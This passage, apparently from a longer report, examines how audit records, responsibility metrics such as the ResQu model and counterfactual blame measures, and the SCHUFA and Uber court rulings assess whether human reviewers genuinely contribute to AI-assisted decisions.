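Those reviewers became careless because someone misinformed them, but people can also become careless by using a tool that usually works. Nicolas Spatola has studied this over repeated use, and his paper *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) summarises two strands of his work. In one, a set of experiments on human and algorithmic expertise, outside advice changed people's decisions and confidence, and human advice had more influence than algorithmic advice.

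In his later research, systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time than systems that supported people's own deliberation. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. Spatola's article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports the direction of these findings but not their scale.

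Detecting this kind of decline would require comparing the same person's success at catching errors in, say, January and June, and recording whether the software had been supplying answers or prompting the person to think. A log of one afternoon's decisions would not reveal it. Spatola recommends that public agencies test whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system.

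*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but also made less effort when a prediction was confident. To interpret a quick decision, an auditor would therefore need to know how confident the system had appeared. Spending less time on confident predictions may be sensible if the confidence is justified, but an auditor can't tell whether it is from the log without separately checking the system's accuracy.

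These results may not fully apply to banks and insurers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave crowd workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. When specialists did a task that matched their real work, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. A claims doctor has more reason to be careful than a crowd worker, but she may also have a long queue and a monthly scorecard, and few experiments include those pressures.

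### What each trace is worth

Review time is the easiest trace to collect. A very short time is persuasive evidence that a reviewer didn't read the file, since nobody reads a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a longer time is much weaker evidence that they did. The heavy reliers in Liu and colleagues' experiment paused for a long time and still accepted the errors. If the lender required two minutes on every refusal, an officer could answer email until the time was up. The log would then be worse evidence than before, because it would no longer contain the six-second confirmations that used to stand out.

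A record of which documents an officer opened is better evidence of what she could have known. If the applicant's payslips contradict the model's income figure and the officer never opened them, she can't have found the contradiction there. Opening a document is only weak evidence that she read it, because it may sit unread on a second screen. Officers who know that managers count openings can also click through every attachment in a few seconds. The record should therefore show which pages mattered to the outcome, though an auditor can often identify them only after someone has found the error.

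Older research supports recording the reviewer's judgement before the advice appears. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data protection authority, describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human, although all of it came from humans. The more expert doctors rated the supposed AI advice lower, but the advice, good or bad, affected their diagnoses whatever its label. Barot suggests that the doctors may have been influenced because they saw the advice before forming an opinion, rather than because they especially deferred to algorithms.

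If a reviewer records her judgement before seeing the AI's advice, an auditor can see when she changed her mind, but not whether she recognised a good argument or just gave in. She may also record the first judgement without thinking. If the model recommends refusal for nearly every file, an officer can type "refuse" each time before the recommendation appears and seem to have reached the same view independently. Even a sincere first judgement can be prejudiced. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the preferences that professionals stated beforehand influenced their choices about equally with and without a tool.

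Override rates are even harder to interpret. Suppose the lender's model is wrong in 20 of 1,000 refusals. An officer who finds and reverses all 20 has an override rate of 2 per cent. A colleague who reverses 20 refusals at random to meet a 2 per cent quota has the same rate, but on average she would correct fewer than one wrong refusal and overturn more than 19 sound ones. The rate can also change as people get used to a tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

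A good AI system needs few overrides, but it can also make its reviewers worse. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that keeping people vigilant costs more as the AI's errors become rarer. In an earlier experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Ethan Mollick, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), reports that recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with poorer AI or none.

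Inserting known errors as tests comes closest to measuring what an organisation wants to know. The lender could put wrong recommendations into the queue, stop them before any letter goes out, and count how many the officer catches. The queue would also need sound recommendations that the lender has checked, because an officer who overrides everything would catch every planted error. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people assessed AI-written plans and drafts and were scored both on errors they missed and on sound work they rejected. They were generally less accurate on tasks with planted errors than on error-free ones.

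Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, and *Counting the Bandages* warns that such errors can overstate how many natural errors people catch. People also tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, so adding errors to the queue may make reviewers more alert than usual. Adding only a few keeps the test realistic but makes the result imprecise. If an officer catches 12 of 20 planted errors in a year, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. Like a blind second review, even a precise rate would reveal nothing about one applicant's file.

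For the organisation, though, a general rate may be enough. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It also cites British child-welfare experts who did correct wrong advice, so an organisation can't assume either result for its own staff.

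### When the approver takes the blame

All five traces are about the reviewer, and that may be the wrong focus. The person Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge" is also what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone is a human who takes the blame and so protects the technology. A record with a named approver on every line could make this easier by giving the company someone to blame whenever something went wrong.

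It could also discourage the disagreement that oversight is supposed to produce. Barot notes that responsibility is a burden, and that departing from a system can seem unattractive if people would otherwise attribute the decision to the algorithm. Gaudeul and colleagues' longer report on the Joint Research Centre's experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends giving reviewers a way to justify their overrides, which would help explain a disputed decision. But if reviewers must write a paragraph to override the system and can agree with a click, tired reviewers have another reason to agree.

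Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a more formal version of the scapegoat objection. They borrow a model from computability theory in which a machine can stop partway through a calculation and consult an outside source, called an oracle. Here the oracle is a person. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if the person's possible answers lead to different sets of possible results. The power to halt the machine with no result doesn't count. Chiodo and colleagues use this to distinguish three arrangements:

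- In *trivial monitoring*, the machine makes no real queries, so the person can only let it finish or stop it.
- In *endpoint action*, the machine makes one real query at the end, and the person's answer becomes the result.
- In *involved interaction*, the machine makes more than one real query, possibly with no fixed limit, and continues its work using the answers.

If the loan officer can only block a refusal and leave the application undecided, her role is trivial monitoring, though Baum and Laux would call her a gate. If rejecting the recommendation grants the loan, she performs an endpoint action. Her screen might look the same in both cases, so a record would have to include what the "reject" button did.

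Chiodo and colleagues then sort the failures of such arrangements into five categories: the machine's components, the process and workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands. They based the list on ethics consultations with start-ups and compared it with existing research. Readers can use it to look for causes, but not to estimate how common each one is.

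Their main example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The Uber employee at the wheel had been told to keep hands and foot hovering over the controls. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying them, because Uber had not programmed it to recognise someone crossing the road outside a marked crossing. It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, about the time a person takes to react. The employee had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit.

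Chiodo and colleagues find failures in all five categories. The fifth is that the law held the employee liable and not the company. The employee was inattentive and bears some blame, but Uber had designed a job that required staying alert for long periods with nothing to do, and its software gave a warning too late to be useful.

Chiodo and colleagues recommend giving the person a larger part through involved interaction where possible, but they say this brings an "unavoidable" trade-off between explanation and responsibility. Each real query makes the process a little easier to explain, because it shows what information the machine needed at that point. But as the person's answers shape the machine's next steps, and those steps shape the next questions, it becomes harder to tell whose contribution caused the result. With a single approval at the end, the person's contribution is easy to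 identify, but the machine's work stays hidden.

Their argument is theoretical, and "unavoidable" seems too strong. Suppose an officer answers 12 questions about an applicant in the lender's software, which then refuses the loan. If the lender keeps the answers and the exact version of the model, an auditor can run the case again with one answer changed. This may show that counting the applicant's overtime pay would have reversed the refusal. The method gets difficult when several answers matter only in combination, or when the model doesn't give the same output twice, so the trade-off remains in complicated arrangements.

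The other half of the claim is also weak, because a single approval shows who finished the process but is a poor guide to who deserves the blame, as Chiodo and colleagues' own list of failures makes clear. For cases where nobody can separate the causes, they suggest learning from British asbestos litigation. Workers had developed a deadly cancer after exposure at several employers, and nobody could show which one had caused it. The courts made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure there. A similar rule for AI could divide damages between a company and its suppliers without treating the last person to click as having decided everything.

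A fuller record can also clear the reviewer. The best evidence in the Uber employee's favour is the time of the car's warning, which is known only because the car recorded more than who was at the wheel. A loan officer accused of overlooking a false income figure could use a saved copy of her screen to show that the figure looked normal. If she had to make 400 decisions in an eight-hour shift, the record could show that she had an average of 72 seconds for each. A note that she had reported the problem in March would help her more than proof that she had opened the file.

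This defence depends on what the employer records and whether the reviewer can access it. The log would also contain her worst decisions, and anyone who makes thousands of decisions will have some that look careless in isolation. At NaviHealth, the most helpful evidence for a case manager accused of cutting a stay short would be the company's staff target, which is missing from the patient's file.

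## The ResQu model: measuring how much the human contributed

An override rate shows how often a reviewer departs from the system's advice, but not how much of the final result came from her. Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a way to measure that share in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Their formula scores a person working with an automated system from 0, if the system's side of the process completely determines the outcome, to 1, if it has no bearing on the outcome.

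Douer and Meyer use "responsibility" to mean causal responsibility, a person's actual contribution to outcomes. They distinguish it from role responsibility, which covers the duties a person must answer for, and from legal liability. A loan officer may have to answer for every refusal but have almost no influence over who gets refused, and Douer and Meyer want to expose such gaps.

### Uncertainty as a yardstick

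The score uses *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An event that always turns out the same way has an entropy of 0, and the toss of a coin that lands heads 95 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.29 bits. Entropy is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible result by the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that probability, then adding up the products.

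*Conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty that remains after someone learns a related fact. Reading a weather forecast that is always right leaves no uncertainty about tomorrow's rain, while reading a worthless one leaves as much as before.

Douer and Meyer divide a decision into four steps: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. On the automation's side, Y₁ to Yₘ are the values it measured, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selected. Z is the action finally taken. The person's score is then

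Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

where H is entropy and the vertical bar means "given". (Douer and Meyer print a slash instead of the bar, which is easy to misread as division.) The bottom of the fraction is the total uncertainty about the action. The top is what remains for someone who knows everything on the automation's side. Since the model assumes that no noise arises inside the system, any remaining uncertainty must come from the person.

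For a system that only sorts cases into two classes, Douer and Meyer shorten the formula to H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z), where Y is the system's classification. This version suits the lender, whose model recommends either granting or refusing each loan.

### Scoring the loan officer

Suppose the model recommends refusal for half of all applications, and an officer makes the final decision on every one. If she always agrees, anyone who knows the recommendation also knows the outcome. The remaining uncertainty is 0 bits out of 1, so she scores 0.

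If she instead reverses 5 per cent of recommendations at random, in both directions, half the applicants still get a loan and the total uncertainty is still 1 bit. Someone who predicts the outcome from the recommendation will be wrong one time in twenty. The remaining uncertainty is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29 bits, and dividing by the total of 1 bit gives a score of 0.29. The score is much higher than the 5 per cent of decisions she changed because entropy rises steeply with the first few departures from a predictable pattern, so it doesn't measure the share of loans she decided.

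If she ignores the recommendation and flips a coin, knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict her choice. The remaining uncertainty is 1 bit out of 1, so she gets a perfect score.

So the score measures unique influence, not quality or care. As with override rates, an officer who reverses exactly the 5 per cent of recommendations that are wrong gets the same result as one who reverses 5 per cent at random, provided her corrections are also spread evenly between grants and refusals. An officer who reverses every recommendation changes every applicant's outcome but scores 0, because her decisions are completely predictable from the recommendations.

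The score also depends on which cases the lender counts. The officer in the original example confirmed only refusals, while the model granted loans by itself. If the lender calculated her score from the refusals alone, the recommendation would never vary, so knowing it would remove no uncertainty about the outcome. Even a single reversal in 1,000 cases would give her a score of 1, and with no reversals the formula would divide zero by zero. If the lender counts all applications, an officer who reverses 5 per cent of the recommended refusals and changes none of the grants scores about 0.14.

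The short formula can also give her too much credit. Suppose she overrides the model whenever a rejected applicant owns a home, and home ownership is one of the model's inputs. The short formula gives her some credit because her decisions look partly unpredictable from the recommendation alone. The full formula takes all the model's inputs into account, and they predict her decisions entirely, so she scores 0. If she calls an employer and learns something that wasn't in the model's inputs, her decision can raise the full score as well.

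### Why better automation lowers the score

Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and needs an operator's involvement before it fires. They calculate the score of an ideal operator, who knows how reliable the machine is, shares its designers' goals, and perfectly combines its classification with the operator's own separate information. They express ability as "detection sensitivity", or how well someone can tell targets from non-targets.

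In calculations with the ResQu model, the operator's score is below 20 per cent when the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and close to zero when it is more than triple. An operator who weighs mistakes very differently from the designers should rely less on the machine. In one example, this raises the score from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

They also find that an operator who must authorise each attack can have the same score as one who may only abort it. The two roles differ causally, as gate and switch, but their information flow is identical if timing is ignored. Douer and Meyer therefore argue that "simplistic demands" to keep a human in the loop can be misleading. A person contributes significantly only by bringing independent information or better judgement. This helps the critics who would hold the system's owner responsible, because the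 owner decides how good the automation is and what information the reviewer gets. But in this model even a perfectly rational person should score low when the machine is much better, so a low score is not in itself a sign of bad oversight.

### Students, rectangles and a red light

Real people may not behave like the ideal operator. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the ideal operator's score with the score based on people's actual choices and with their own sense of how much they contributed.

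Sixty students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality-control workers. In each trial, they saw a rectangle representing a factory product. Defective products made up 40 per cent of the total and tended to be longer than sound ones, but the lengths of the two groups overlapped. A red or green square showed an automated system's verdict, and the student then accepted or rejected the product. Students earned one point for a correct choice, lost one for rejecting a sound product, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

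Each student did 100 trials with a system that was right 69 per cent of the time and 100 with one that was right 87 per cent. The first 50 trials with each system were mainly for practice. Half the students got rectangles that were hard to tell apart, so on their own they could do only about as well as the weaker system. The other students could in principle match the better one.

A second experiment, with 30 students, used only the hard rectangles and two high-sensitivity systems. One system was set very cautiously, so it flagged almost every defective product but also 65 per cent of the sound ones.

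| Student's own ability | System | Ideal score | Measured score | Self-rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low, second experiment | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low, second experiment | Sensitive but very cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

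The theory predicted the overall pattern well, but in both experiments it was far off for students with low ability who worked with the accurate system. They should have left nearly everything to the system, but they overestimated themselves, and their measured scores were more than three times the ideal. In the first experiment, they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the coloured square. Their higher scores went with worse decisions, so a lender that rewarded its officers for high ResQu scores could end up with more mistakes.

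The students' sense of their own responsibility was much closer to what they actually did. Across the six rows, average self-ratings and measured scores had a correlation of 0.94. This shows only that the two tend to rise and fall together, because nobody can say whether 2.5 on a seven-point scale is too high or too low for a measured share of 46 per cent. Two groups had the same measured share, 85 per cent, but one rated its contribution at 4.9 and the other, which worked with the very cautious system, at 4.2.

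Douer and Meyer's statistical analysis suggests this was because the self-ratings depended more on how good the system seemed than on how much the student had actually contributed. If the same is true at work, asking loan officers how much they influence decisions would partly measure their opinion of the software.

The students, mostly engineering undergraduates, learned after every trial whether they had been right. A loan officer may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted and will rarely find out whether someone she refused would have repaid. That should make it harder for her to judge both the model's ability and her own.

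### A tank of spoiled milk

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli dairy. When a sensor signals that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels on average, while climbing up to check a tank that turns out to be empty costs about 750 shekels in lost production.

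Alerts are correct 99.975 per cent of the time. The operators thought they could tell whether a tank was empty about nine times in ten without them. Even if an operator believes that a tank still holds milk when an alert comes, the tank is empty 99.8 per cent of the time. The cheapest policy is to obey every alert, and an operator who does so has a ResQu score of 0.

The researchers then told five members of staff a story in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator they asked assigned the operator in the story little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker all assigned a great deal. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal. They also say their laboratory study had found that people assign more responsibility to others than to themselves, but in that study Douer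 and Meyer report that students rated another person's responsibility much like their own.

The score of 0 is a good defence of the operator's policy but only a partial defence of what happened that morning. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the tank about half an hour earlier, and a full tank normally lasts four hours, so a call to the supervisor would probably have exposed the false alert. The average covers all alerts, most of which came with no such clue, whereas the people judging the operator knew how the story ended.

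### From the average to one refusal

An applicant refused a loan has a similar problem, because they can learn little about their own file from a score for the officer's whole year. A single application provides only one recommendation and one outcome, which is not enough to estimate a probability. Other methods start from the individual outcome and change the facts around it.

The simple counterfactual test changes only the person's action. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern show its weakness with an election that Mr B wins by 11 votes to 0. If any one voter had switched sides, he would still have won by 10 to 1, so by this test no individual vote was a cause of his victory.

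Halpern and Pearl's definition of *actual causation* deals with this by letting other facts change too. Roughly, an action is a cause if both it and the outcome happened, and the outcome would have depended on the action under some other arrangement of the circumstances. A further condition ensures that the changed circumstances don't produce the different outcome by themselves, and another excludes anything superfluous from the cause. Suppose five of the other voters in the election had chosen the opponent. The result would have been 6 to 5, and each remaining vote for Mr B would have been decisive. This holds whichever five voters switch, so each of the 11 votes was a cause.

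Chockler and Halpern turn this into a *degree of responsibility*, 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the action decisive. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a degree of 1/6, because five other votes must change before theirs becomes decisive. In a 6–5 election, k is 0 and each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1. Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that research has found the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

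The officer who always clicks "confirm" has a ResQu score of 0, but under this method her click has a degree of responsibility of 1 if rejecting the recommendation would have granted the loan. If she copies whatever the model recommends, the recommendation also has a degree of 1. Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1, as they do here, so a court could not use them directly to divide damages.

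The lender's rules can change the result. Suppose rejecting a recommendation requires a supervisor's consent, and the supervisor would have refused. The officer's action would then be decisive only if the supervisor's answer also changed, so k is 1 and the officer's degree of responsibility is 1/2. To calculate this, an auditor would need to know how the supervisor would have answered a request that the officer never made.

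Douer and Meyer considered a measure of this form but set it aside because it describes a known set of actions in a world without chance, and they wanted an average that designers could use in advance. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) identifies a different weakness. Suppose that overturning a refusal requires a compliance officer and at least one of two loan officers. All three have a degree of 1/2, although the compliance officer is indispensable and either loan officer can replace the other. The Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they might join, would give the compliance officer two-thirds and each loan officer one-sixth.

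None of these numbers reflects what the person knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person could have expected their action to have, given what they knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows who. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

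The calculation can also use what someone should have known. If a doctor didn't know that a drug was dangerous for patients with high blood pressure, a calculation based on his own beliefs assigns him no blame, but he may have a lot if he should have read the warnings and checked. For a loan officer, the result would depend heavily on whether a false income figure was on her screen or in an attachment the lender expected her to open.

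### Judging the decision by what was known

In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and the chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, use the case to ask whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning, given how many warnings are false. They propose two measures of human responsibility for a single event.

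One measure is the person's share of the information behind a decision. It compares what a rational person would estimate from the system's information alone, from their own information alone, and from both. The closer the combined estimate is to the one based on the person's own information, the larger their share.

In Douer and Meyer's example, a system raises an alarm, which alone implies a 72 per cent chance of a real problem. The person has seen strong evidence that nothing is wrong, which alone implies a 1 per cent chance. Together, the two sources imply a chance of about 8 per cent. The person's share of the information is 79 per cent, although the system is generally the better detector.

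The other measure compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best available action. With the costs and benefits in the example, ignoring the alarm has an expected value of 7.6 and obeying it has an expected value of −8.4. The person ignores it, so the decision gets the full reasonableness score of 1, even though the problem turns out to be real.

Judging a decision by what the person knew rather than by how it turned out is an advantage. But the reasonableness formula uses exponentials, so the score, which runs from 0 to 1, depends on the unit of value. An action worth £1 less than the best one scores 0.37 if the auditor works in pounds and almost 0 in pence. The ranking of the options is sound, but the score means little unless everyone agrees on the unit.

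Another limit is that the information measure describes how a rational person would have combined the evidence, while an investigator can usually observe only what the actual person did. An officer could therefore have a large measured share because the file contained strong evidence, even if she never read the file.

### Recent work on people and AI

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the counterfactual approach to groups of agents whose actions have uncertain results. The framework is general and was not designed for people who review AI advice. The paper also covers how agents should choose their strategies if they know how responsibility will be assigned. A loan officer who knew her ResQu score mattered could raise it by reversing a few decisions at random.

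*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants judged who had caused a crime. In one version, an AI told a person to make money, and the person independently decided to hack banks. Participants gave the person an average causality rating of 92 and the AI 25. They also judged the person more causal and more blameworthy than the AI when the AI had specifically told the person to hack bank accounts. Choosing to commit a crime is very different from approving a loan refusal, but the result suggests that people may blame the human named in a record regardless of the share a formula assigns them.

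*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) introduces CoTrace, a method for tracing how a person and an AI shape a task's goals and requirements during a conversation, before any final choice. According to the position paper *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), the CoTrace findings suggest that the AI may have little influence on the overall direction but more on small decisions, which users do not always notice. For example, an officer might decide to review an applicant's spending, while an assistant suggests which three months to examine. The position paper adds that such a trace can't determine who is responsible when an AI-shaped judgement causes harm.

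### What the audit trail must hold

Each method needs different information, and the lender's one-line log is not enough for any of them.

| Method | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| ResQu score | Recommendations and outcomes for a representative set of cases, including grants and agreements; the model's inputs for the full formula |
| Simple counterfactual test | The options open to the person and what each would have done |
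| Degree of responsibility | Every other person, rule and system that could have changed the outcome, and how their actions combine |
| Degree of blame | All of the above, plus what the person knew or should have checked beforehand |
| Single-event measures | The model's error rates, the evidence the person had from elsewhere, and the costs and benefits of each option |

The record must also show when the model or the officer's duties changed, because the ResQu formula assumes stable behaviour. An average across two versions of the model, or across an officer's first week and third year, may describe neither. A small sample can also mislead. An officer who reverses 5 per cent of recommendations at random has a 36 per cent chance of reversing none in her next 20 cases, which would make her score 0.

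Missing events can inflate her score. If a separate fraud check blocks some loans after she has approved them and the log omits the check, the outcomes will look less predictable from the model's recommendation, and the formula will count that unpredictability as her contribution.

### Agreement with correct advice

Even a complete record leaves one problem, which two invented officers illustrate. Half of the lender's applicants should be refused, and the model is right 95 per cent of the time. The first officer reads every file without seeing the model's recommendations. She is also right 95 per cent of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the model's. The second reads nothing and copies the model's recommendations, except for 9.5 per cent that he reverses at random.

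Both officers agree with the model in 90.5 per cent of cases, and both score 0.45 on the short formula. But she makes about 50 mistakes per 1,000 applications and he makes about 136. Her score is well below 1 even though the model had no influence on her, because she and the model both respond to the same facts about the applicants. If she and the model were each right 99 per cent of the time, her score would fall to 0.14. The formula can't distinguish an officer who follows the model from one who agrees with it because both are right.

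The same difficulty affects methods for a single outcome. Suppose the model correctly recommends refusing an applicant a loan and an officer confirms the refusal. She may have reached the same view from the file and would have refused the loan whatever the model recommended. Or she may have followed the model and would have granted the loan if it had recommended that. Halpern and Pearl's method needs her response to both recommendations to distinguish these cases, but the record contains her response to only one.

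An override shows that something other than the advice influenced her decision, and accepting wrong advice shows that she failed to correct an error. Her contribution is hardest to judge when she agrees with correct advice, because her agreement shows neither.

Hiding the recommendation on a random sample of files would show only how much it usually affects her. To test its effect on this applicant's case, the lender could show her the same file a month later with the opposite recommendation. But she might remember the case or have become stricter since, so her second answer would be uncertain evidence of what she would have done the first time.

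## The SCHUFA and Uber rulings: courts ask who really decided

When an officer agrees with correct advice, her agreement does not show whether she or the model made the decision. A court may still have to settle that question, because in Europe the decision's lawfulness can depend on it. Two courts approached it differently in 2023. The EU's highest court treated a credit score as the decision if lenders relied on it heavily, no matter who signed the refusal. An Amsterdam court examined the role of employees who Uber said had reviewed its software's findings, and found too little evidence that they had contributed anything.

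### Why companies added a signature

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A company can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The company must then provide safeguards, including the chance for the person to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result. It must also explain the logic involved to the person.

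Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A lender whose officers confirm every refusal can argue that the article does not apply, so the lender needs neither an exception nor the safeguards. *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the word "solely" as a long-standing concern.

European regulators tried to limit this loophole in guidelines quoted in lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Dutch law professor's site. Under the guidelines, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and considers other factors in making the final decision. According to the slides, the human involvement must also be more than symbolic. That rules out a script that presses "confirm", but it is unclear whether an officer who looks at a file briefly and agrees would be sufficiently involved.

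### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores predicting how likely people are to repay. It compares each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes they will behave alike. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a woman known in the case as OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong.

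SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but said the individual factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against the company, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

The Wiesbaden judges saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of the score, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges asked the EU court whether the score itself could be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

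The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), answered yes. It worked through three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The Court read this term broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so this condition was met.
- The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, which was enough.

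The Court thus looked for human involvement in the calculation of the score and found none. It considered the bank's behaviour only to judge how much the score affected people. On this reasoning, a bank employee who spent an hour on OQ's file would not have made the score less automated. Bank staff could change the result only by overriding low scores often enough that the bank no longer drew strongly on them.

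The legally relevant decision is therefore the agency's calculation rather than the officer's approval. The agency needs one of Article 22's exceptions and must provide the safeguards and the explanation. The Court wanted to prevent companies from avoiding Article 22 by dividing a decision between them. That aim supports the critics who would hold a system's owner responsible for its results.

But lenders also had control, because they choose the cut-off score for refusing a loan. Another bank with a lower cut-off might have lent to OQ. The ruling also makes Article 22's coverage of an agency's scores depend on how its customers use them, so an agency would need to know how often banks lend to people who score badly.

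### How strongly is "strongly"?

The Court did not say what percentage of the time banks must follow a score for it to count as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional law, points out that the score counted as one because of the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about what banks do. If a bank lends to a third of its low-scoring applicants, the score might therefore count as a decision or might not.

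How often a lender refuses low-scoring applicants is also an imperfect measure of the score's influence. A lender might refuse 950 of 1,000 such applicants when its officers would have refused 900 of them without seeing the scores. The judgment leaves open whether a lender could use such a blind comparison to show that it does not draw strongly on the score.

The SCHUFA ruling also leaves open what happens when a lender builds its own model. The Court was concerned about a gap in legal protection because the agency, the lender and the applicant were three separate parties. A lender that owns the model has the information an applicant needs, so a court has less reason to treat the score as a separate decision. The human review then matters more, as it did in the litigation over Uber's own software.

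The Court left it to the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. They doubted that it did, because the relevant provision regulates the use of scores rather than their creation.

### Uber's two reviewers

Four drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber accused them of fraud and permanently closed their accounts. Uber denied that software alone had made the decisions. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the company said its software detected possible fraud and a specialised team then investigated. Uber said the team followed internal protocols and used its own knowledge and experience, and that two team members had to agree before an account was closed.

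As Uber described it, this review was much stronger than the lender's single click, and the district court accepted Uber's account in 2021. But EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested this account. The ruling therefore established little about what the two employees did.

The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found for three of them on this point. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, Uber told the court that its fraud software applied dozens of rules and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its protocols required staff to analyse facts beyond the software's findings before confirming or ruling out fraud.

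This described how a review was supposed to work, but Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions about the three drivers. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side, and it concluded that Uber had based the decisions solely on automated processing. Fountain Court, another barristers' chambers, quotes the court's view that the reviews were not much more than a "purely symbolic act".

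The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account. Neither side disputed that the interview took place, and the court considered it enough to make actual human intervention plausible.

An interview can give the reviewer information that the software lacks, which Douer and Meyer consider one of the main ways a person can contribute. It also makes the driver an outside witness to the conversation, whereas no one outside the company can know whether two employees opened a file. But an interview doesn't prove that the reviewer made a difference, since an employee can listen and then follow the software anyway.

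Lack of contact with a driver is weaker evidence that the two employees simply followed the software, because they could have studied the driver's trips carefully without calling anyone. The court found that Uber had not shown enough. If each employee had recorded what they checked and why it confirmed fraud, the result for the other three drivers might have been different.

### Who had to prove what

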